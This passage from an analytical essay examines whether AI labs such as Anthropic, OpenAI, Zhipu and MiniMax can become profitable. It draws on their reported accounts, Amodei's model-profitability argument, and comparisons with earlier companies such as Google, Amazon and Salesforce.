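| Revenue if growth were tenfold a year | 3,630 | 6,450 | 11,470 |
| Actual revenue | 4,731 | 11,555 | 16,956 |
| Actual revenue above that path | 30% | 79% | 48% |
| Compute expense | 3,385 | 5,560 | 9,863 |
| All other costs | 3,013 | 5,021 | 7,660 |
| Revenue per $1 of compute | $1.40 | $2.08 | $1.72 |
| Operating result | −1,667 | 974 | −567 |

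The second quarter fits Amodei's argument well. It was the only profitable quarter and the one in which revenue exceeded the path by the widest margin. Revenue rose by 144 percent that quarter, while compute expense rose by 64 percent. But revenue was also above the path in the other two quarters, and Anthropic lost money in both. In the first quarter, revenue exceeded compute expense by $1.3 billion, so the loss came from staff and other costs that the model leaves out.

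Amodei's model also implies that high demand should have left less compute for research, but the limited evidence suggests the opposite. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, puts Anthropic's cost of serving customers at $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026, up 135 percent from a year earlier. That is about 27 percent of its compute expense, compared with 44 percent in the first half of 2025. Anthropic earned nearly $7 of revenue for each dollar of this cost, up from little more than $1. If these figures are right, its finances improved mainly because it earned far more from each unit of inference, and research kept most of the compute. The split between research and serving customers is uncertain, though, because the article's figure for research computing is larger than the company's entire compute expense.

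### Buying compute at short notice

Amodei's model assumes that a lab can't get more compute when demand exceeds its forecast. Anthropic got more in that situation in May 2026, when it agreed to rent data-center capacity from SpaceX. According to SpaceX's prospectus, quoted by Willison (2026), the capacity began to arrive within weeks, for $1.25 billion a month through May 2029. Either company can end the agreement on 90 days' notice. The two companies signed more deals through October, and Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, puts their total value at up to $120.5 billion.

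A lab that can rent compute quickly doesn't have to cut research when demand is high. Suppose the hypothetical lab has revenue of $210 billion but wants to keep $50 billion of compute for research. It needs another $20 billion of compute at usual prices, for which it pays $30 billion if short-notice capacity costs 50 percent more. A lab that underestimated demand would then still make a profit, but of $80 billion instead of $110 billion.

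The third quarter was less favorable to Anthropic. According to its amended prospectus, as quoted by Cape Fear Advisors, the company received $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments, at a significantly higher price than under its multi-year contracts. That was about half of its compute expense. The remaining $4.9 billion was less than it had spent on all compute in the second quarter, so the increase came entirely from short-term capacity and had little to do with data centers ordered a year or two earlier.

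One explanation for the loss is that Anthropic underestimated demand when it signed its long-term contracts and had to make up the shortage at high prices, which would reverse Amodei's rule. Another is that the rule holds over a much shorter period, and Anthropic rented compute in the spring and summer for growth that didn't come. Compute expense rose by 77 percent in the third quarter. If revenue had risen as much, it would have been $20.5 billion, and Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $3 billion. Telling which explanation is right would require not only the accounts but also the forecast Anthropic was using when it rented the capacity.

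Compute also caused only part of the loss. Revenue rose by $5.4 billion between the second and third quarters and compute expense by $4.3 billion, so in Amodei's model the third quarter would have been better than the second. Anthropic's other costs rose by $2.6 billion, mostly because of the charge for matching employees' donations. The company remained profitable on adjusted figures, but Nolan reports that its margin fell from 19 percent to 15 percent, largely because of the short-term compute. If compute had cost the same per dollar of revenue as in the second quarter, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.1 billion even with the donation charge.

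The terms of the SpaceX deal may also have affected when Anthropic first made a profit. Analytics Drift points out that Anthropic paid a reduced fee in May and June, two of the three months in its profitable quarter. The full fee for those two months would have been $2.5 billion. The reduction wasn't simply a discount, because Anthropic was not yet receiving all of the capacity, but an extra $1 billion in fees would have turned the quarter's $974 million profit into a small loss.

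Shorter lead times make forecasting easier, but demand can change within a few months. Mowshowitz attributes Anthropic's weaker third quarter partly to a strong rival model from OpenAI and to customers' dislike of several Claude Opus models. He also mentions claims that usage is usually low at that time of year. A lab can plan for seasonal changes, but when it orders compute, it can't know how good its competitors' next models will be.

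Anthropic has tried to depend less on long-range forecasts. In the data centers it is setting up with partners, it secures space early but waits to order chips until it knows its needs better, according to Cape Fear Advisors. Kahn reports that it also offers lower prices to business customers who commit to minimum spending over several years. In June 2026, the company had about $10.8 billion of contracted sales still to deliver, compared with at least $475 billion of planned purchases from its main cloud partners.

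That leaves Anthropic exposed to the error that Amodei considered most dangerous. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong*, thinks the company could struggle to pay for its commitments if demand for its products is close to saturation. Anthropic could end the SpaceX rentals on 90 days' notice once their initial periods expire in early 2027, but it would still owe much of the money for its other commitments.

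## The view that costs will rise as fast as revenue

A lab that stops improving its models can expect to lose customers, perhaps quickly. Anthropic's revenue comes mainly from pay-per-use sales, much of it without long-term contracts, according to its prospectus, quoted by Rubio-Licht (2026) in *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem*. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals unless AI can speed up its own research.

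If labs have to keep improving their models to keep their customers, they must keep spending on research to maintain their revenue, however large they become. For this reason, SiliconANGLE (2026) argues that training is part of the direct cost of what a lab sells. Growth doesn't solve the problem, because rivals are growing too and each lab has to spend its extra income to keep up. In the extreme case, costs grow at the same rate as revenue, so the growth gap is zero and a lab with an operating loss never breaks even.

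### Profitable models in an unprofitable company

Amodei gives a more hopeful account of the same spending. He told Stripe co-founder John Collison on the podcast Cheeky Pint in August 2025 that a lab can lose more money every year even though each of its models is profitable. *AI Models as Standalone P&Ls* quotes his example, in which a lab trains a model for $100 million in 2023. That model earns $200 million in 2024, while the lab spends $1 billion on a successor. The successor earns $2 billion in 2025, while the lab spends $10 billion on the next model.

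| Year | Revenue from the current model, $ million | Cost of training the next one | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0 | 100 | −100 |
| 2024 | 200 | 1,000 | −800 |
| 2025 | 2,000 | 10,000 | −8,000 |

Each model earns twice what it cost to train, but the company's loss grows eightfold and then tenfold. Amodei compared this to owning a profitable company and using its income to start a much more expensive one.

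The general condition is simple. Let T be the training cost of the current model. The model returns m times that cost after the lab has paid for inference, and the next model costs k times as much to train. In the year when the lab sells one and trains the other, its result is

mT − kT = (m − k)T

The lab loses money while k is greater than m. A model is profitable if m is greater than 1, so a lab has profitable models but an operating loss when m is between 1 and k, as in the example, where m is 2 and k is 10. Amodei acknowledged that he had left out inference costs, which would lower m. The condition also leaves out marketing and administration costs.

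If m and k stay the same, revenue and costs both grow k-fold each year. The lab in the example spends $5 for every dollar of revenue in both 2024 and 2025, so the growth gap is zero. But the lab could make a $10 billion profit in 2026, on revenue of $20 billion, if it trained another $10 billion model instead of a $100 billion one. The break-even date depends on when k falls below m, which is hard to predict from past growth rates.

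Amodei described two ways the escalation could end. Models may become too large to scale up further, in which case k falls and the lab becomes very profitable. Or models may stop improving, leaving the lab with an expensive model that brings in little new revenue. If the $10 billion model brought in only $2 billion, the same as its predecessor, the lab would lose $8 billion on it, about seven times the combined profit from the first two models.

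### What GPT-5 earned and cost

The figures in Amodei's example are invented, so they can't show whether m is greater than 1. *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026) is the most detailed attempt to measure m for a real model, OpenAI's GPT-5. The study is by the research group Epoch AI and the newsletter Exponential View. Epoch AI discloses that it has commercial relationships with both OpenAI and Anthropic.

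OpenAI's costs were available only for the company as a whole, so the revenue estimate covers everything it sold while GPT-5 was its main model, from August 7 to December 11, 2025. Monthly revenue had passed $1 billion in July and was about $1.7 billion by the end of the year. Smooth growth between those points would put revenue for the period at about $6 billion.

They estimated inference costs from a reported gross margin of 33 percent for 2025, which implied spending of $8.8 billion that year. They assigned GPT-5's four months a share of this in proportion to revenue and added a little for other computing, which brought the total to just over $4 billion. That left about $2 billion of gross profit, or a gross margin of about 30 percent, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 25 to 45 percent.

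The first version of the study, in January 2026, had a lower figure for inference costs and therefore a higher gross margin. The authors revised it in March after receiving new information and comments from people familiar with the matter. They also lowered their estimate of marketing costs, because they concluded that OpenAI's reported marketing expense included the computing used by people who don't pay for ChatGPT. Free users account for 40 to 50 percent of inference. On the study's figures, counting that inference as marketing would raise OpenAI's gross margin for 2025 from 33 percent to about 66 percent without changing its profit.

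Other operating costs used up the gross profit. The estimate includes about $1 billion for staff, $0.5 billion for marketing and $0.2 billion for administration. The staff figure assumes that 40 percent of employees' share awards related to running models and the rest to research. The median estimate of the operating margin before research was −5 percent, with a range from −30 to 10 percent. These margins exclude the roughly 20 percent of revenue that OpenAI owed Microsoft, which would have cost it another $1.2 billion.

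To estimate the research cost, the authors assumed that work on GPT-5 began after OpenAI released its previous reasoning model, o3, in April 2025. They estimated that OpenAI spent $15 billion on research that year and that about 35 percent of it, or about $5 billion, fell in the four months before GPT-5's launch. The gross profit of $2 billion covered two-fifths of that, so m was about 0.4. With m that low, OpenAI would have lost money even if the next model had cost no more to develop than GPT-5.

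One reason was that GPT-5 didn't stay in front for long. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken it within three months, and OpenAI replaced it after four. At about $0.5 billion of gross profit a month, it would have needed ten months to earn back $5 billion. The authors also tried treating its replacement, GPT-5.2, as part of the same project. By February 2026 the combined gross profit was about $4 billion, against at least $7 billion of research spending, and they thought another three months might close the gap.

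OpenAI's audited accounts, whose main figures Zitron published in June 2026, show that research and development cost $19.2 billion in 2025, well above the study's estimate of $15 billion. Cost of revenue was $7.5 billion, less than the study estimated. Applying the study's method to these totals gives gross profit of about $2.6 billion during GPT-5's period and research spending of $6.7 billion before it. The ratio of gross profit to research spending is still about 0.4, because the two errors nearly cancel.

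OpenAI's results look better if, as in Amodei's example, a model earns its money the year after it is trained. OpenAI's gross profit in 2025 was about $5.6 billion and its research spending in 2024 was $7.8 billion, so m, the ratio of the two, was about 0.7. Even by this measure, its models didn't pay for themselves, and OpenAI then spent about 2.5 times as much on research for their successors.

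### Deciding which research a model should pay for

Sevilla and colleagues acknowledge that there is no clear way to decide how much research to attribute to GPT-5. Earlier reasoning models such as o1 and o3 contributed to it, and failed experiments may have too. During GPT-5's four months, OpenAI was already working on later models, which will also benefit from research done for GPT-5. Including more of the early work lowers m, while assigning some of GPT-5's research to its successors raises it.

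Defensible values of m vary widely, depending on which research costs are assigned to a model. Epoch AI estimates that the final training run, the computation that produces the finished model, took only 9.6 percent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. If the same share applied to the four months before GPT-5's launch, the final run cost about $0.3 billion, and GPT-5 earned roughly seven times that in gross profit. So m was about 7 if GPT-5's costs include only its final run, and 0.4 if they include all the research of those months. A chief executive who says that each model is profitable may be right if only the final run is counted, but a lab can't produce a final run without the earlier experiments.

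Operating profit counts all of a period's research costs against that period's revenue, so dividing those costs among models can't turn a loss into a profit. Dividing them can only help a forecaster judge whether the loss would disappear if the lab stopped increasing its research spending.

Anthropic's models do seem to earn more than they cost to develop, as Amodei claimed. By Kahn's figures, the company's revenue in the first half of 2026 exceeded its cost of serving customers by $13.9 billion, more than its total operating expenses in 2025. Those figures are uncertain, but even if all of Anthropic's compute in that half had gone to customers, it would have had $7.3 billion left, about as much as it spent on compute in all of 2025. The company has stayed close to break-even because it keeps spending more on its next models. Its compute spending is growing fourfold a year, compared with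 threefold for OpenAI, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

Anthropic is also the best evidence against the view that costs must keep pace with revenue. In *Anthropic's S-1, more on "Mo' Money & Mo' Problems"*, Parekh (2026) stresses that Anthropic's revenue had begun to grow faster than its spending on compute. Over the year to the third quarter of 2026, revenue rose about twelvefold, three times as much as compute would have risen at Epoch AI's rate. A supporter of the pessimistic view could answer that rivals needed time to respond, and that compute grew faster than revenue in the latest quarter, though one quarter is too little to show that the earlier pattern has ended.

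Sevilla and colleagues were optimistic about AI companies despite their result for GPT-5. They argued that investors often accept losses from a fast-growing company, and gave the example of Uber, which accumulated a deficit of $32.5 billion before its first profitable year in 2023. They expected ads to bring OpenAI between $2 billion and $15 billion a year, and thought that cheaper inference, more business customers and more users could add to its profits. They also considered that research costs might grow as fast as revenue, but didn't estimate how likely this was. This leaves a gap in their case, because extra revenue helps only if the lab doesn't have to spend it on research.

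### Competition and cheap models

Zitron wrote that OpenAI's losses were growing at a dramatic rate and that he was not sure how the company could become sustainable or profitable. Its operating loss did grow from $8.8 billion in 2024 to $20.9 billion in 2025, but revenue grew faster than costs (3.5-fold versus 2.7-fold). A growing loss doesn't by itself show that costs are growing as fast as revenue, so critics also need to argue that competition will prevent the gap from closing.

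Price competition could do this by lowering m. Axios' *Don't get used to cheap AI* describes labs that keep prices low and subsidize subscriptions to win customers. It predicts that prices will rise once public shareholders demand profits. That would help the labs, but a lab can raise its prices only if customers don't have a good cheaper alternative.

Chinese companies release many of their models openly for anyone to download and run, and Fortune (2026) reports that Chinese models are now competitive with American ones and far cheaper. At one point in mid-July they held the top five places on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose among models. An open model limits what a lab can charge for anything of similar quality, even if few customers switch. *AI Models as Standalone P&Ls* points out that Amodei's example, in which a $10 billion model earns $20 billion, fails if open models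 catch up after six months. If the model earned that revenue evenly over a year and customers left halfway through, it would earn $10 billion, and m, the ratio of its revenue to its cost, would fall from 2 to 1.

The overall price trend suggests this is a serious danger. In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the price of AI was falling 13-fold a year. At that rate prices more than halve in four months, which is how long GPT-5 was OpenAI's main model. Falling prices hurt a lab less if its inference costs fall too, but they still reduce what it can earn from research it has already paid for.

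One reply is that cheap models have so far taken a much larger share of usage than of revenue. China's six leading AI companies earn about 10 percent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI. The two American labs also earn most of the revenue among AI start-ups, according to the title of The Information's *Anthropic and OpenAI's Share of AI Startup Revenues Rises to 89%*. The labs could still face pressure to lower prices, however, and Anthropic has already cut some.

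Sevilla and colleagues also reply that profits are often high in industries with few sellers, because customers have few alternatives. They add that labs can specialize, as Anthropic has done with software development, and so keep customers even when a rival's model is better overall. Future models that learn continually from a customer's work might make switching even harder.

A standard model of competition, the Tullock contest, helps show what these replies depend on. Several labs compete for a total gross profit of G, and each wins a share equal to its share of all research spending. A lab that spends x while its rivals together spend Y keeps

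Gx/(x + Y) − x

Suppose labs compete for a total gross profit G, and each lab's share of it equals its share of total research spending. A lab that spends x on research while its rivals together spend Y has a profit of Gx/(x + Y) − x, which is highest when GY/(x + Y)² = 1. With n equal labs, Y is (n − 1)x, so each lab spends G(n − 1)/n² and together they spend G(n − 1)/n. Two labs would spend half of the gross profit on research, three would spend two-thirds, and ten would spend 90 percent.

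In this model, research spending rises in proportion to gross profit, as the critics expect, but the labs still keep some of that profit. If costs grow as fast as revenue, a lab's margin stays constant, and a constant margin can be positive. The pessimistic conclusion requires the further claim that competition leaves the labs no profit.

Costs could rise as fast as revenue if customers care strongly about having the best model. Suppose a lab that spends 1 percent more than a rival wins 1.5 percent more business. Research then takes 1.5 times the share of gross profit that it would if business grew in proportion to spending, and with three labs that is all of it. Having few competitors therefore protects profits only if customers don't all switch to the leading lab. This is probably why specialization matters more to the argument than the number of labs.

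OpenAI's spending is higher than even this harsher version of the model predicts. In 2025 it spent about $3.40 on research for each dollar of gross profit, and no company would do that to win a share of the profits available that year. It must expect the market to become much larger. Competition for current customers is therefore only part of the reason for its losses, and if the market didn't grow as expected, OpenAI would have good reason to cut research.

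A lab can lower k by slowing its research, but if it does so alone, it risks falling behind, which would lower m too. If investors refused to fund any lab's next model, all the labs would have to slow down together, and each existing model would stay competitive for longer. Then k would fall while m rose, so a funding crisis could make the surviving labs profitable. They would still have to pay for the compute they had already committed to buy and find some use for it.

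### The accounts of Zhipu and MiniMax

Two Chinese developers, Zhipu and MiniMax, provide another test because both listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 and now publish regular accounts. They face the conditions the critics describe, with many rivals and low prices. But both are so small that their results may not indicate how a market leader would perform. Zhipu's revenue in the first half of 2026 was about $142 million, less than 1 percent of Anthropic's.

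The figures below come from Zhipu's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) and MiniMax's announcement of the same title. The operating loss is revenue minus the costs in the table and leaves out some small items, such as unpaid bills.

| First half of each year | Zhipu, 2025 (RMB million) | Zhipu, 2026 | MiniMax, 2025 ($ million) | MiniMax, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
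| Revenue | 191 | 954 | 30.4 | 116.6 |
| Cost of sales | 95 | 702 | 26.7 | 95.8 |
| Research and development | 1,595 | 2,131 | 124.3 | 296.9 |
| Selling and administration | 394 | 281 | 47.7 | 57.2 |
| Operating loss | −1,893 | −2,161 | −168.3 | −333.3 |
| Costs per 1 of revenue | 10.9 | 3.3 | 6.5 | 3.9 |

Results from Zhipu and MiniMax do not support the claim that costs rise as fast as revenue. Zhipu's revenue grew fivefold while its total costs grew by half, and MiniMax's revenue grew 3.8-fold while its costs grew 2.3-fold. Research spending also grew much more slowly than revenue at both companies, by 34 percent at Zhipu and 139 percent at MiniMax.

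Zhipu's and MiniMax's results don't support the claim that each model is profitable. Zhipu's gross profit was RMB 252 million, about 16 percent of what it had spent on research a year earlier, and MiniMax's was 17 percent. Both companies would have made a large loss even if they had kept research spending at the previous year's level, so the growth of that spending explains only part of their losses.

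The direct cost of serving customers did keep up with revenue. At Zhipu it grew more than sevenfold, and the gross margin fell from 50 percent to 26.4 percent as the company moved from installing models on customers' own computers to selling access online. The margin on the online business rose from about zero to 24.6 percent. MiniMax's gross margin rose from 12.1 percent in the first half of 2025 to 17.9 percent a year later, but it was 25.4 percent for 2025 as a whole, according to CnTechPost's *MiniMax reports 159% revenue surge in 1st post-IPO earnings* (2026). That implies a margin of about 34 percent in the second half of 2025, so the margin has since fallen by almost half.

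Evidence on prices is mixed. The Standard reports that Alibaba, ByteDance and Moonshot have been cutting theirs, but Zhipu says it roughly doubled its average price for pay-per-use access between the start of 2026 and late August, while usage rose more than 40-fold. Zhipu also says its inference cost per token fell by 80 percent. If both changes had applied throughout the half-year, its online gross margin would have been above 90 percent. The margin was lower, perhaps because most of the improvement came late in the period or because customers moved to models that cost more to run. But in August Zhipu released a model that it says is better than its own GLM-5.2 at a tenth of the price, which shows how quickly a developer can undercut its own models.

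Zhipu's accounts also show a weakness in the break-even formula. Its revenue and total costs had a growth gap of about 1.2 per year, which puts break-even in the spring of 2027. But at a gross margin of 26.4 percent, the cost of serving customers would take up about three-quarters of revenue at that point. To break even by then, Zhipu would have to cut spending on research, selling and administration to about half its current level. The formula doesn't account for this because it doesn't reflect the change in Zhipu's costs from mostly research to mostly inference, which will grow with sales.

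A better calculation keeps the gross margin constant, lets research spending grow at its recent rate and holds selling and administrative spending steady. If revenue continues to grow fivefold a year, Zhipu breaks even around the end of 2027. Analysts cited by Mo and Baptista in *China's Zhipu AI revenue quintuples in first half, loss narrows* similarly expect an adjusted profit by 2028. These analysts also expect revenue of RMB 5 billion for 2026, which would require more than four times as much revenue in the second half as in the first.

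## The view that earlier software companies are the best guide

Zhipu and MiniMax are still making losses, but many older technology companies also lost money for years before they became profitable. A forecaster can start with how long those companies usually took to make an operating profit, then adjust for whatever is unusual about a particular lab.

The main reason to use earlier software companies as a guide is that a lab's own history is short and unsteady. Forecasts based on Anthropic's 2025 accounts gave break-even dates more than 12 years apart, depending on whether the forecaster used annual or half-yearly figures. Forecasters also can't predict a company's decisions from its growth rates. A company that runs short of money may cut its costs sharply, and one that sees a large opportunity may give up a profit to pursue it. Earlier companies have done both, so their histories give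 some idea of how often to expect such decisions.

Analysts faced the same problem in the internet boom. McKinsey's *Valuing dot Coms*, written when Amazon was worth $25 billion and had never made a profit, advised them to start from a fast-growing company's future instead of its current results. They should picture the company in a mature industry, with moderate growth and a sustainable gross margin, and then work back to the present. This method can help estimate how profitable a lab will eventually be, but the date of its first profit depends on how soon it matures and how much it spends before then.

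### Eight companies

The table shows the first full financial year in which each company made an operating profit. The figures for Facebook, Salesforce, Zoom, Palantir and Snowflake are approximate. The growth gaps are annual, so they are not directly comparable with the quarterly gaps given earlier for Anthropic.

| Company and founding year | First year of operating profit | Years taken | Revenue growth that year | Cost growth that year | Growth gap | Afterwards |
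|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 1998 | 2001 | 3 | 352% | 123% | 0.71 | Stayed profitable |
| Facebook, 2004 | 2009 | 5 | 186% | 57% | 0.60 | Stayed profitable |
| Salesforce, 1999 | Year to January 2004 | 5 | 88% | 50% | 0.2 | Losses again from 2011 to 2015 |
| Zoom, 2011 | Year to January 2019 | 8 | 118% | 107% | 0.05 | Stayed profitable |
| Amazon, 1994 | 2002 | 8 | 26% | 9% | 0.14 | Stayed profitable |
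| Uber, 2009 | 2023 | 14 | 17% | 7% | 0.09 | Larger profit in 2024 |
| Palantir, 2003 | 2023 | 20 | 17% | 2% | 0.14 | Larger profit in 2024 |
| Snowflake, 2012 | None by January 2025 | | 29% | 30% | −0.01 | Lost $1.5 billion on revenue of $3.6 billion in the year to January 2025 |

Three of the eight companies made an operating profit within five years, and five had done so within eight years. Anthropic, founded in 2021, has had one profitable quarter in its first five years but no profitable year. OpenAI was founded in 2015, so it has already taken longer than most of these companies. But it spent its early years mainly on research, and Every's *OpenAI Is a Once-in-a-lifetime Startup* (2025) counts its commercial life from the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022. On that count, OpenAI is four years old, and taking eight years would mean a first profit around 2030. The choice of starting date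 affects this comparison more than any difference between the companies' growth rates does.

Of the seven profitable companies, Google, Facebook, Salesforce and Zoom made their first profit while revenue was doubling or nearly doubling. Amazon, Uber and Palantir made theirs when revenue was growing by no more than 26 percent a year and costs had almost stopped rising. Both routes can lead to lasting profits, so a company doesn't need fast growth to make its first profit, and growing fast doesn't mean that profit is still far away.

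### Google made a profit while revenue more than quadrupled

Google is the best example of the first route. The figures below come from its prospectus, *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (Google, 2004).

| $ million | 1999 | 2000 | 2001 | 2002 | 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 0.2 | 19.1 | 86.4 | 347.8 | 961.9 |
| Total costs | 6.7 | 33.8 | 75.5 | 161.4 | 619.4 |
| Operating result | −6.5 | −14.7 | 11.0 | 186.5 | 342.5 |
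| Costs per $1 of revenue | $30.62 | $1.77 | $0.87 | $0.46 | $0.64 |

Google began by licensing its search engine to other websites. In late 2000 it launched AdWords, which let advertisers buy text ads without dealing with a salesperson, and it attributes its first profit to that program. Google had already built the search engine, and displaying an ad beside the results cost very little. In 2001 the direct cost of revenue was only 16 percent of sales, and research and development was 19 percent.

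The break-even formula would have been fairly accurate here. At the growth rates between 1999 and 2000, it predicts break-even in September 2000. If revenue and costs moved smoothly between the middle of 2000 and the middle of 2001, revenue actually passed costs around April 2001. The formula was about seven months early, mostly because revenue had grown 87-fold from almost nothing and could not grow that fast again.

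Anthropic's first profit looked much like Google's. Google added 62 cents of costs for each extra dollar of revenue in 2001, and Anthropic added 61 cents in the second quarter of 2026. Google then added only 33 cents per extra dollar in 2002, and its early profits lasted because later customers cost less to serve than its first ones. Anthropic instead added $1.29 per extra dollar in the third quarter, though one quarter is a much shorter test than a year.

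Google's costs later grew faster than its revenue too. In 2003 its revenue rose 177 percent and its costs rose 284 percent, a growth gap of −0.33. Nearly all of the difference came from stock-based compensation, which rose from $22 million to $229 million. Google still had an operating margin of 36 percent because it had entered the year at 54 percent. If the same gap had continued, Google would have fallen into a loss about 16 months later. Anthropic's margin in its profitable quarter was 8 percent, so a much smaller reversal was enough to return it to a loss.

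Google's margin depends on how it counts revenue, as Anthropic's does. The prospectus deducts from revenue the share of advertising fees that Google passed on to other websites. *Quarterly Report on Form 10-Q* (Google, 2004), published a few months later, counts that share as both revenue and a cost. Operating profit for the first quarter of 2004 is $155 million in both documents, but the margin is 40 percent in the prospectus and 24 percent in the quarterly report. Comparisons of margins between companies can easily be wrong by the same 16 percentage points.

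### Amazon and Uber made a profit after growth slowed

Amazon's sales grew by 68 percent in 2000 while its costs grew by 61 percent, and it had an operating loss of $864 million. The growth gap was 0.04 a year, so the formula would have predicted break-even in late 2006. Amazon made its first annual operating profit in 2002, more than four years earlier.

| $ million | 1999 | 2000 | 2001 | 2002 | 2003 |
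|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 1,640 | 2,762 | 3,122 | 3,933 | 5,264 |
| Total costs | 2,246 | 3,626 | 3,535 | 3,869 | 4,993 |
| Operating result | −606 | −864 | −412 | 64 | 271 |

The formula failed because Amazon changed course. Sales growth fell to 13 percent in 2001, which by itself would have made the loss much worse, but total costs fell by 3 percent. The company restructured that year and gave up office space. Costs other than the direct cost of goods fell from $1.52 billion in 2000 to $0.93 billion in 2002. Much of that fall came from the end of large write-offs on businesses Amazon had bought during the boom, so running costs fell by less. Even so, the growth gap widened from 0.04 to 0.15 in 2001, the year that growth slowed the most.

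Net profit took longer and was less steady. Amazon made its first quarterly net profit, $5 million, at the end of 2001, more than seven years after it was incorporated, according to the textbook chapter *14.2 Real Options*. In the next quarter, Amazon (2002) reported an operating profit of $2 million but a net loss of $23 million. Its second quarterly net profit, $3 million, came at the end of 2002, though E-Commerce Times notes that it still had a net loss of $149 million for the year. Interest on its debt, $143 million in 2002, was more than twice its operating profit. Both profitable quarters included Christmas, so neither was evidence that Amazon could make a net profit all year round.

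Uber took longer but followed a similar route. When the pandemic cut its revenue by 21 percent in 2020, Uber cut costs by 30 percent, from $22.7 billion to $16.0 billion, according to Finboard's *Uber Technologies, Inc*. Revenue then grew faster than costs. Uber reported that revenue grew 83 percent in 2022, although the value of customers' bookings grew only 28 percent. Part of the difference arose because a change of business model in Britain led Uber to count more of each fare as revenue. In 2023 revenue growth slowed to 17 percent and cost growth to 7 percent. Uber made an operating profit of $1.1 billion that year, after a loss of $1.8 billion in 2022.

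*Uber's first profitable year brings another milestone* (Lung, 2024) calls 2023 Uber's first full year of operating profit. Sevilla and colleagues describe 14 years of net losses before 2023, but Fast Company points out that Uber made a net profit in 2018 because its investments gained value. Investment gains also provided $1.6 billion of its $1.9 billion net profit in 2023. A forecaster who used net profit would therefore date Uber's profitability to 2018, five years too early.

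### Salesforce returned to losses to grow faster

Salesforce sells business software by subscription. In the year to January 2011, it made an operating profit of $97 million on revenue of $1.66 billion. The next year, revenue rose 37 percent, costs rose 48 percent, and the company made an operating loss of $35 million. This was the first of four consecutive annual operating losses before it returned to profit in the year to January 2016.

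About half of the first year's extra costs went to marketing and sales, where spending rose from $792 million to $1.17 billion. If that spending had grown only as fast as revenue, Salesforce would have made an operating profit of about $51 million. Its operations also brought in about $590 million more cash than they used, so the company was in no danger of running out of money.

Spending of this kind can make sense for a subscription business. Suppose a company spends $1.50 to win a customer who then brings in 80 cents of gross profit a year. The company loses 70 cents in the first year but makes a profit on the customer before the end of the second. The faster it adds customers, the worse its current results look, because it pays to win each customer before earning the money back.

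A loss like this is a choice if the company could stop the extra spending and keep its existing revenue. Salesforce could probably have done that for several years, because its customers had built their sales departments around its software. Labs are in a weaker position, because they could soon lose customers if they cut research. Anthropic's third-quarter loss was partly a choice, since it could have made a smaller commitment to match employees' donations. The compute it rented at short notice is less clearly a choice, because some of it may have been needed to serve customers.

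### A model of Amazon from before it was profitable

Schwartz and Moon (2000), in *Rational Pricing of Internet Companies*, tried to value Amazon when it had made nothing but losses. Their model is useful here because it combines growth that slows over time with explicit assumptions about costs. Revenue R grows at an expected rate μ, which gradually falls towards a normal rate m:

dR/R = μ dt + σ dz₁

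dμ = κ(m − μ) dt + η dz₂

The terms with dz are random shocks. The constant σ sets how much revenue varies around its expected path, η sets how much the growth rate itself varies, and κ sets how quickly unusually fast growth fades. Costs have a part that rises with revenue and a fixed part:

costs = vR + F

Schwartz and Moon started with Amazon's revenue of $356 million a quarter, growing at 11 percent a quarter. They expected growth to fall towards 1.5 percent a quarter, with half of the drop happening in about ten quarters. They set variable costs (v) at 94 percent of revenue and fixed costs (F) at $75 million a quarter. Amazon had $906 million in cash, and the model treated it as bankrupt if the cash ran out.

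They ran 100,000 simulations of the next 25 years. The average value of the company was $5.5 billion, and it went bankrupt in 28 percent of the runs. Their estimate of $12.42 a share was less than a sixth of the market price. They also changed one assumption at a time to measure how much each one mattered:

| Assumption changed | Value of Amazon, $ million | Runs ending in bankruptcy |
|---|---|---|
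| None | 5,457 | 27.9% |
| Initial growth of 12.1% a quarter instead of 11% | 6,558 | 22.8% |
| Growth fades 10% faster | 4,282 | 29.9% |
| Fixed costs 10% higher | 5,253 | 35.6% |
| Variable costs of 95% of revenue instead of 94% | 4,349 | 37.1% |

Raising variable costs by one percentage point of revenue reduced Amazon's estimated value by a fifth, because it raised the revenue needed to break even. Amazon breaks even when quarterly revenue is F/(1 − v), where F is quarterly fixed costs and v is variable costs as a share of revenue. That is $1.25 billion if v is 94 percent and $1.5 billion if it is 95 percent. Without the random shocks, Amazon would have reached the lower figure after about 4.6 years and the higher one after 5.8. The slowdown in revenue growth delayed break-even even more, since Amazon would have reached the lower figure after about 2.9 years if revenue had kept growing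 at 11 percent a quarter.

This sensitivity comes from Amazon's thin margins. For OpenAI, whose cost of revenue was 57 percent of sales in 2025, raising variable costs by one percentage point of sales would raise break-even revenue by only 2 percent. Its break-even date depends far more on F, which for a lab is mostly research spending and isn't fixed.

Schwartz and Moon used their judgment to assume lower cost ratios than Amazon's accounts showed, because with the historical ratios Amazon would never have made a profit in their model. They were right to assume lower costs, but Amazon's actual costs were lower still. Its sales averaged $983 million a quarter in 2002. With the assumed costs it would have lost about $16 million a quarter, but it made an operating profit of about $16 million.

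This is good evidence against simply extending a young company's own record. It is weaker evidence for relying on comparable companies, because Schwartz and Moon mostly used analysts' projections and their own judgment about costs. Their later paper, *Rational Pricing of Internet Companies Revisited* (2001), treats costs as uncertain too and lets the company raise more money. Both changes would suit AI labs, which have survived their losses by repeatedly raising money.

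### How overheads follow sales

Companies usually expect overheads to grow more slowly than revenue. Anderson, Banker and Janakiraman (2003), in *Are Selling, General, and Administrative Costs "Sticky"?*, measured this for 7,629 American companies from 1979 to 1998. When a company's yearly sales rose by 1 percent, its selling and administrative costs rose by an average of 0.55 percent, but when sales fell by 1 percent, these costs fell by only 0.35 percent. Anderson and colleagues call such costs sticky, and suggest that managers keep staff and equipment through a downturn because dismissing people and hiring replacements later is expensive.

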